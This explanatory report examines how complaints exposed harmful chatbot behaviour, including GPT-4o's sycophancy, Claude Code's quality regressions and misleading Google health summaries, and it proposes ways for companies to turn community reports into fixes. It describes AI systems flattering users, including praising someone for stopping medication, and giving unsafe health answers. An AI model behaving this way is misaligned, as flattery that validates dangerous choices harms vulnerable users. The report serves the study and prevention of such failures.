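The most worrying examples concerned medication. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reports that people on Reddit discussed how ChatGPT seemed to encourage users who said they had stopped taking theirs. One answer included the words "I am so proud of you" and "I honor your journey". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025), the Reddit user who received that answer had said only that he was going to stop, and nobody appears to have established whether he did.

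Some of the examples were deliberate tests. VentureBeat (2025) reported that an X account that often criticises AI had posted a prompt from an imaginary user who had stopped taking medication and left their family. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes what may be the same exchange, but presents it as a user's own account and adds that the user heard radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. A test prompt can show that a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but not that a patient received one.

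ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a joke gift and suggested investing $30,000 in it, according to another VentureBeat (2025) article.

It is unclear how much these posts influenced OpenAI. The company credits "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", which could mean public complaints, private ratings or both. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it thanked everyone who had spoken up. Press accounts give public complaints a larger role, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's most vocal users objected right away. OpenAI's staff were certainly following the discussion. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that the chatbot "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and the head of model behaviour answered questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback. The public posts probably added to the pressure, but OpenAI might have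 reached the same decision from its own data.

OpenAI had received a different kind of warning a month earlier, in March, when Altman and other leaders got a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. These people were delighted with ChatGPT, so a system that looked only for complaints would have missed them. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

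Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored in the rollback, from late March, was also sycophantic. In May, after the rollback, Allan Brooks began the conversation that convinced him he had broken encryption. The complaints had led OpenAI to withdraw the obviously absurd version, but GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

The episode shows why an answer can get good ratings and still draw complaints. A thumbs-up comes from the user the answer pleased. When a screenshot is posted on Reddit, people ChatGPT has not flattered can read the exchange, and many of them will know that praising someone for stopping their medication is dangerous. They can also put the same question to the chatbot themselves, which a rating alone would not let them do.

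OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the numbers look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes. It admitted that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work.

### Complaints that Anthropic could not reproduce

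Most people recognise extreme flattery, but it is harder to tell whether a chatbot has become slightly worse. Anthropic found this when programmers complained about Claude Code, its coding tool, in spring 2026. The case concerns the general quality of answers, not health advice, but it shows in detail how a company can struggle to interpret complaints.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

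| Change | Effect | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude spent less effort on each task by default | Users found it less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions | It became forgetful and repetitive | 26 March to 10 April |
| A new instruction told Claude to write less | The quality of its code fell | 16 to 20 April |

Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but at first could not easily distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic's staff and tests did not initially reproduce the faults. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find, and the company took more than a week to identify its cause. A broader set of tests later linked the instruction to write less to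 a 3% drop on one test.

Users had also prompted the first change by complaining that Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic reduced the default effort, and other users then complained that Claude had become less intelligent. Fortune (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, initially defended the reduction as a response to feedback.

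Some users felt that Anthropic had dismissed them. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency.

Anthropic gave users more explicit credit than OpenAI had. It said it was ultimately able to find and fix the problems because of people who used Claude Code's feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online". It promised to test every change to the tool's system prompt more widely, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the same version as the public. It also opened an account on X to explain its decisions.

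Patients will find it harder than programmers to supply examples as good as these. A programmer can run Claude's code, see it fail and post the steps for others to repeat, but a patient cannot safely test a doubtful answer about a drug by taking the drug.

### What happens to complaints inside a company

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents accounts from 12 people at nine technology companies of how they had involved users in looking for harmful behaviour in AI products. Nine of the 12 had collected feedback through crowdsourcing or from people using a product, and four had built reporting features into products.

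The practitioners wanted users' help because their own teams had blind spots. One worked on language software for a community whose language nobody on the development team spoke. Users' accounts also helped them persuade colleagues that a problem was worth fixing. Five said they used direct quotes from users for this, and one found that bad experiences moved business owners more than graphs did.

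Managers wanted numbers. When one practitioner offered "a complex story" instead of the percentage of users who disliked a recommendation, a product manager called this distracting and counterproductive. OpenAI faced a similar choice between numbers and testers' impressions in April 2025, when its A/B results were good but a few testers felt uneasy.

Counting votes can hide the most useful reports. One practitioner described a case where everyone found a sample inoffensive except "auditor number 39", who had noticed something the others had not. In ordinary crowdsourcing, a company might discard that person's answers as unreliable. Similarly, if 100 people rated a health answer that recommends potassium-rich foods, the only kidney patient among them might be the only one to notice the danger.

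Eight of the 12 also said that companies put some users' problems ahead of others'. One explained that if a large group from a major research institute and a single user from a community college both raised concerns, the business team would have to deal with the institute first. This practitioner called it "yelling power", and it could help explain why Brooks received mostly generic replies.

Companies also fear publicity. Six participants raised this concern, including one whose users had looked for the worst possible output and turned it into a story for social media instead of reporting it to the company. Another said a user's report would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us". Yet NEDA withdrew Tessa because of public screenshots, so users may reasonably doubt that a private report would work as well. Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from computer security, in which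 whoever finds a fault gives the company a fixed time to repair it before making it public. That time would have to be short for dangerous health advice.

All the participants worked in the United States and cared strongly about the subject, so their accounts may make companies seem more receptive than they usually are. Deng and colleagues asked mainly about bias, not medical errors.

### Reporting a harmful health answer

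A ChatGPT user can give an answer a thumbs-down or write to OpenAI's support team, as Brooks did, and FLARE-AI accepts reports about any general-purpose system. DeVerna and colleagues' statement that no channel lets users report harm from AI health guidance is therefore too strong if taken literally. But a channel that accepts complaints does not necessarily identify injuries.

A thumbs-down alone doesn't show whether an answer bored someone or put them in hospital. It also records how a person feels when they read the answer, but the harm may come much later. The man with bromide poisoning became ill after three months. He might well have given the answer a thumbs-up at first, and he would then have had to find the old conversation and change his rating once he became ill.

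Anthropic's feedback command helped programmers, and Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* tells website owners what to do if an AI answer misattributes their content, but neither is designed for a patient who followed bad AI advice.

In January 2026, Google changed some health answers after public criticism, but the fault was found by a newspaper. The Guardian reported that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, gave misleading information about liver tests. According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), the summaries gave normal ranges without mentioning that these depend on factors such as age, sex and ethnicity. A reader could therefore have compared their result with the wrong range and felt reassured.

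Google removed its AI summaries for two questions, about the normal ranges for "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests", according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). But slightly reworded questions could still produce a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Google would not discuss individual removals but said it acts when summaries lack context. Removing the two summaries protects people who use those exact words, but to protect everyone else, Google would need to correct how its system handles test ranges in general.

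### When users want a model that may harm them

In April 2025, users complained that GPT-4o was too flattering. In August, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and more likely to challenge delusions. Many users complained that the new model was too cold. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

The dispute continued for months. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that an OpenAI executive confirmed in late September that ChatGPT might switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the decision.

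People who protested the removal of GPT-4o had practical reasons as well as emotional ones. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks. One person who used it in a creative business called its sudden removal "a huge blow". Others objected mainly to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they cannot represent all ChatGPT users. Wu collected 61,846 posts over eight months and found that people also questioned whether the new models were adequate replacements and how OpenAI had made its decisions.

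Some users believed that GPT-4o, which OpenAI was withdrawing, had saved their lives. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him manage chronic pain, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima.

The case for withdrawing GPT-4o also involves risks to people's lives. The same article reports that a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The Human Line Project said that most of the 300 cases it had collected by then involved GPT-4o. People briefed on the decision told the newspaper that OpenAI had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o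 at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

In public, OpenAI gave different reasons. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now had the warmth and creativity users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage makes demand look smaller than it was, because only paying subscribers could use the model and they had to select it for each new chat. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, so 0.1% of users would be about 900,000 people, or nearly 2% of subscribers.

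Some critics saw the protest itself as a warning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's concern that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This is plausible, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between millions of pairs of answers. But a company could use the same argument to dismiss anyone who values its product. The argument also doesn't address the complaint of the person whose business relied on GPT-4o, or explain why OpenAI first removed the model without giving people time to adjust.

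The protests and lawsuits cannot show whether GPT-4o did more good than harm, because people it helped have no reason to sue and people who died cannot post under #keep4o. Estrella's account and the families' accounts could all be true. A fair comparison would need to follow similar users of both models and record what happened to them, including those who never complained.

OpenAI tried to satisfy both sides by letting users adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of its newer models. It also had a commercial reason to listen to the protesters. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. If OpenAI judged a warmer model by whether people liked it and came back, it would be using the same measures that had favoured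 the April update.

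## How could a company turn community reports into fixes?

In the GPT-4o and Claude Code episodes, complaints arrived through ratings, feedback commands and public posts, and staff had to work out afterwards what they meant. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a more deliberate process in which people report bad experiences with a particular AI system, someone combines the reports over time, and a pattern that meets an agreed condition triggers action. They knew of no such process in mainstream use for AI.

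Suppose the company wants to act on the forum post by the lithium patient in the earlier example, who took ibuprofen on ChatGPT's advice. The steps it might take, described below, are inferred from practices that other organisations and some AI companies already use, and the results are invented.

### From a forum post to a permanent test

Someone has to send the post to the company, and many reports would probably never get that far. Once members have told the patient to stop the ibuprofen, they have little reason to do more. A moderator who wants to report the post may not know where to write, because developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, as Longpre and colleagues point out. The company could give health forums a single link and a named contact. NASA's analysts screen aviation reports within days, but a report of a possible poisoning should reach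 someone the same day.

Once the patient is safe, a moderator asks for permission to pass on the conversation. Sharing it once, answering questions later and letting the company keep the details are separate requests, and the patient should be free to accept one and refuse the others. Some patients may agree only because they depend on the forum. If this patient refuses, the company can still investigate the problem by asking its own chatbot about lithium and ibuprofen.

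Someone outside the company then removes identifying details, as the Human Line Project did before researchers received its members' chat logs. This can accidentally remove details that trigger the fault. If the original conversation repeatedly produces the dangerous answer and the edited one does not, the editor has cut at least one of those details.

Next, an engineer tries to reproduce the answer. If the chatbot gives it only 1% of the time, the engineer needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. The attempts should also vary what comes before the question. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) warns that existing audits, in which researchers often simulate a user's prompts, can miss harms that arise from the way people use personalised tools. In the lithium case, the engineer might find this:

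| What the user tells the chatbot | Answers that approve ibuprofen with no warning or question, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| "I take lithium. Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" | 3 (1%) |
| Mentions lithium, discusses back pain for ten messages, then asks about ibuprofen | 54 (18%) |
| Asks about ibuprofen without mentioning lithium | 240 (80%) |

The chatbot often loses track of the lithium in the longer conversation, a failure that the direct question would barely show. The last row shows its separate failure to ask about other medicines.

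Two clinicians, preferably including a pharmacist, judge the answers separately, and a third settles any disagreement. A single opinion is not enough, because Cecil and Freedman's medical reviewers disagreed about one time in five. The clinicians also write down what an acceptable answer must contain. Doctors sometimes prescribe lithium and ibuprofen together and monitor the patient's lithium level, so it would be wrong to say that people should never combine them, but the answer should tell people to ask a doctor or pharmacist before starting ibuprofen. A few forum members should also read the warning, because one that seems clear to a clinician may not be clear to a patient.

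The severity rating determines how quickly the company acts. It should depend on the worst likely outcome and the number of people exposed, not on how many people complain. Otherwise the company would address 500 complaints about a chatbot's tone before one complaint about poisoning.

A company also needs to compare reports with one another. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from studying those complaints together. By contrast, officials continually search VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, for patterns. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in individual patients, and later analysis of VAERS reports suggested it was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking down the reports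 by demographic group could have revealed this sooner. A chatbot company could similarly check whether reports of missed drug interactions all come from long conversations.

The company might instruct the chatbot to warn about taking lithium with certain painkillers while engineers work on a lasting solution. This fix could be too narrow, as when Google removed its AI summaries for two questions about liver tests but not for similar ones. It could also be too broad, warning everyone about lithium until people learn to ignore the warning. Engineers should therefore test the fix on differently worded questions, including some from people who don't take lithium. Releasing it gradually, as Anthropic has promised to do with risky changes to Claude Code, would limit the damage from a bad fix.

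The questions then become a permanent test for every new model, much as researchers turned delusional conversations into *DelusionEval*. If engineers also train the model on these questions, it may pass without learning the general rule, so they should keep some wordings out of training. Even if a model gives no dangerous answers in 300 runs, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

Finally, the company replies. Dai and colleagues suggest both a public notice and direct messages to the people who reported the problem. The reply should name the versions affected and anything that remains unfixed, because members who are told only that the problem is "fixed" could trust the next answer too much. The company can also search its logs for other people who received the same answer and warn them, which no forum can do. But that search would include private health conversations, and a badly worded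 warning might frighten someone into stopping their lithium.

### Helping users build better evidence

The lithium patient posted a paraphrase of ChatGPT's answer. Researchers have built tools that help ordinary users produce something an engineer can check.

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes IndieLabel, a tool that lets people test Perspective API, which websites use to score how toxic comments are. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. In about 30 seconds, IndieLabel trains a model to predict how that person would rate a much larger set, according to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022). It highlights comments where the prediction and Perspective's score differ. The user chooses topics to explore, selects examples and writes a report, which takes about half an hour in all.

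Seventeen people without technical training tried it. They found problems that experts had already identified and others that had received little attention. For example, Perspective often missed veiled hate speech but flagged slurs that marginalised groups had reclaimed. Participants sometimes disagreed, as they did over a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected only when people used it as an insult, while others objected to any use. IndieLabel's later public version sends reports to an independent AI Vulnerability Database, as Lam, Pan and colleagues explain in *Anyone Can Audit!*

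This method would not transfer directly to medicine. People are good judges of whether a comment offends them, but not of whether two drugs are safe together. A model trained on 20 of a patient's judgments would repeat the patient's mistakes across thousands of answers. The method might still help patients point out advice they could not follow in daily life, while pharmacists judged drug interactions.

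WeAudit (2025) is closer to a forum because its users discuss and verify each other's findings. Its developers worked with AI practitioners and users to design it for testing software that generates images. Users explore and inspect the images, reflect on possible harms, and write reports. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports that, in a study lasting several weeks, users found subtle failures that others had overlooked. Practitioners considered the reports actionable and wanted to use them in their regular evaluations. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that anyone repaired a fault.

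*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* also describes such tools as limited because no fixed group of users can try everything people might ask, and because inventing harmful material is a greater burden than reviewing it. For medication advice, software could generate hundreds of variations of the lithium question, so patients and pharmacists would only have to review the answers.

### Who should receive the reports

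DeVerna and colleagues want people to have a right to see their health conversations with AI, similar to the right to see their doctor's notes. The lithium patient could then show the exact exchange to a clinician and attach it to a report. Many chatbots already keep a history that users can read, so the right would probably help most with deleted chats, AI search summaries and details such as the model version.

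DeVerna and colleagues want someone to collect and investigate harmful exchanges the way regulators handle drug side effects. Companies would disclose how their models handle health questions and which conversations they flag internally. But a company that reports on itself decides what counts as harm, so DeVerna and colleagues also call for independent researchers to have direct, continuing access to AI systems in use, across every language and population those systems serve.

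A legal right to access may not be enough. The European Union already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access, but DeVerna and colleagues say compliance has fallen well short of the law. Wider access would also expose more sensitive health information, and the researchers leave open exactly who should see what. They write that every major AI company could build these systems today, but do not estimate the cost.

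Unlike an independent body, a company knows when it changed the model, can look up the conversation and can make the repair. However, Dai and colleagues warn that it may define the problem too narrowly or ignore what it finds. An independent body can publish its findings but usually has to rely on public or legal pressure to get a fix. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla used a browser extension to collect examples of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. Independent projects also struggle to find lasting funding, and many close.

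Some evidence from drug safety suggests that reports lose detail when they pass through a company. Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions*, examined 17,897 reports about three classes of diabetes drug. Patients and health professionals sent some directly to regulators, and drug companies forwarded the rest. The table shows how complete the average report was on basic information such as age, sex and outcome.

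| Who sent the report to the regulator | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and other consumers | 82% | 80% |
| Health professionals | 82% | 82% |
| Drug companies | 57% | 69% |

Patients' reports were nearly as complete as professionals' but made up only 4% of the Canadian total and 7% of the British total. Dedefo and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had lost information or the people who wrote to them had supplied less. They measured whether a report included each detail, not whether the detail was correct.

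It would make sense to send the lithium report to the company and an independent body at the same time. The company could start on a fix while the independent body recorded when the company received the report and how it responded. This would make it harder for the company to ignore an embarrassing report.

### Who does the work and who gets missed

Volunteers could end up doing much of a company's safety work. If a moderator spends 40 minutes on each report, 30 reports a month take 20 hours. The company should pay for this work. Dai and colleagues mention paying people whose reports identify a real problem, but that would give nothing to someone who honestly reports an answer that turns out to be harmless, and it could tempt others to invent faults. A fixed payment to the forum through an independent fund might work better, and would make moderators less dependent on the company they are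 criticising.

A company could search public forums itself instead of asking volunteers for reports. But patients write these posts for one another, and some might stop posting if they learned that a company was reading them. A reasonable compromise would be to let the company use a post as a lead, but not store it, quote it or train a model on it without permission. The forum should announce any such arrangement before the search begins.

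Forums will also miss some of the people at greatest risk. DeVerna and colleagues cite research showing that chatbots' health answers are substantially less accurate and less consistent in languages other than English. Suppose a chatbot answers a million health questions in English and a million in another language. It gets 10,000 of the English answers wrong, and users report one in 100 of these errors, or 100 in total. It gets 30,000 wrong in the other language, but users report only one in 1,000, or 30 in total. If the company sets priorities by counting reports, it will work on English first, even though the other language has three times as many errors. It could partly correct for this by repeating every confirmed test in other languages, although that would not reveal faults that occur only in those languages.

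False reports are another problem. Dai and colleagues compare the danger to review bombing, in which many people post hostile reviews together. Repeated testing helps expose invented answers, but a real fault may also fail to reappear. With the reporter's permission, the company can look for the conversation in its logs, which are better evidence than a screenshot. It should not dismiss reports just because many arrive at once, since Tessa's critics were right even though they tested the chatbot within days of each other.

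Companies also have a legal reason to avoid investigating community reports, because a confirmed report is evidence that the company knew about a danger, and an injured patient's lawyer could use it. DeVerna and colleagues recommend extending doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. That liability might push companies to fix problems faster, but it could also make them more reluctant to keep records, which is another reason to give an independent body its own copy.

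### Estimating how many failures nobody has found

A company that repairs every reported fault still won't know how many remain. It can estimate the number with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a forum finds 60 distinct failures, the company's internal monitoring finds 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The forum found 12 of the company's 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of all failures too, the total is:

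60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

Together, the two channels found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different failures, or 44% of the estimated total. About 112 remain undiscovered. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses an equivalent formula to estimate unrecorded deaths. The formula multiplies the number of cases found only by one source by the number found only by the other, then divides by the number found by both. Here, that gives 48 × 28 ÷ 12 = 112.

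*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) reports that engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect software. It also gives Chapman's version of the formula, which adjusts for small samples. Applied here, the formula gives 61 × 41 ÷ 13 − 1, or about 191, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 117 to 265.

That interval allows for chance but not for a more serious problem. The method assumes that the two channels work independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. In practice, both channels are likely to find the same conspicuous failures. Suppose there are really 400 failures, of which 100 are conspicuous and 300 are obscure:

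| | Conspicuous | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that exist | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Found by the forum | 45 (45%) | 15 (5%) | 60 |
| Found by internal monitoring | 25 (25%) | 15 (5%) | 40 |
| Found by both, on average | 11.25 | 0.75 | 12 |

The two lists have the same totals and overlap as before, so the formula still gives 200, half the true number. Because nearly all the overlap comes from conspicuous failures, the two channels appear to have found 44% of all failures when they have found only 22%.

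Sharing information makes the underestimate worse, because the overlap between the lists grows when the company adds the forum's discoveries to its own. Each list should include only what that channel found before hearing from the other.

Other mistakes raise the estimate. If staff overlook four of the 12 matches because users described the same fault differently, the formula gives 60 × 40 ÷ 8, or 300. False alarms also raise it. If 15 of the failures that only the forum found were not real, the estimate should be 45 × 40 ÷ 12, or 150.

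*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because you can't tell from two lists alone whether they depend on each other. Pharmacists' reports could be the third. But even with three sources, the estimate may be well off. Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016), in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease*, tested five methods on simulated populations of 5,000 cases and found that none was unbiased in all eight scenarios. In the most complicated scenario, methods that allowed for a case's earlier detections came within 20% to 30% of the true number.

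### Testing with known errors

A company can also measure how well forum members detect errors by using errors it already knows about. It could invite volunteers from the forum to a closed session and tell them that some of the answers they'll see are wrong, but not which ones. It should never post wrong medical advice on a live forum, where someone might follow it. The answers would concern invented patients and medicines that the volunteers don't take. Every screen would be labeled as test material, in case someone shared a picture of it. An ethics committee would approve the plan, and a pharmacist would explain every error before the volunteers left.

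Suppose the session includes 40 wrong answers mixed with correct ones, and the company runs its internal monitoring on the same material. The volunteers find 16 of the errors, the monitoring finds 12, and 10 appear on both lists. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of 16 × 12 ÷ 10, or about 19, instead of 40. The company would learn that the two channels tend to miss the same errors, and that its estimate of 200 failures in real use is probably much too low. It could also use the correct answers to measure how often volunteers raise false alarms.

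The volunteers would probably do better than members of an ordinary forum, because they know that some answers are wrong. The company can test its own staff more realistically, without showing false advice to any patient. It could add reports of old, repaired failures to its intake queue without telling the people who process them, then count how many reach a clinician with the right severity rating.
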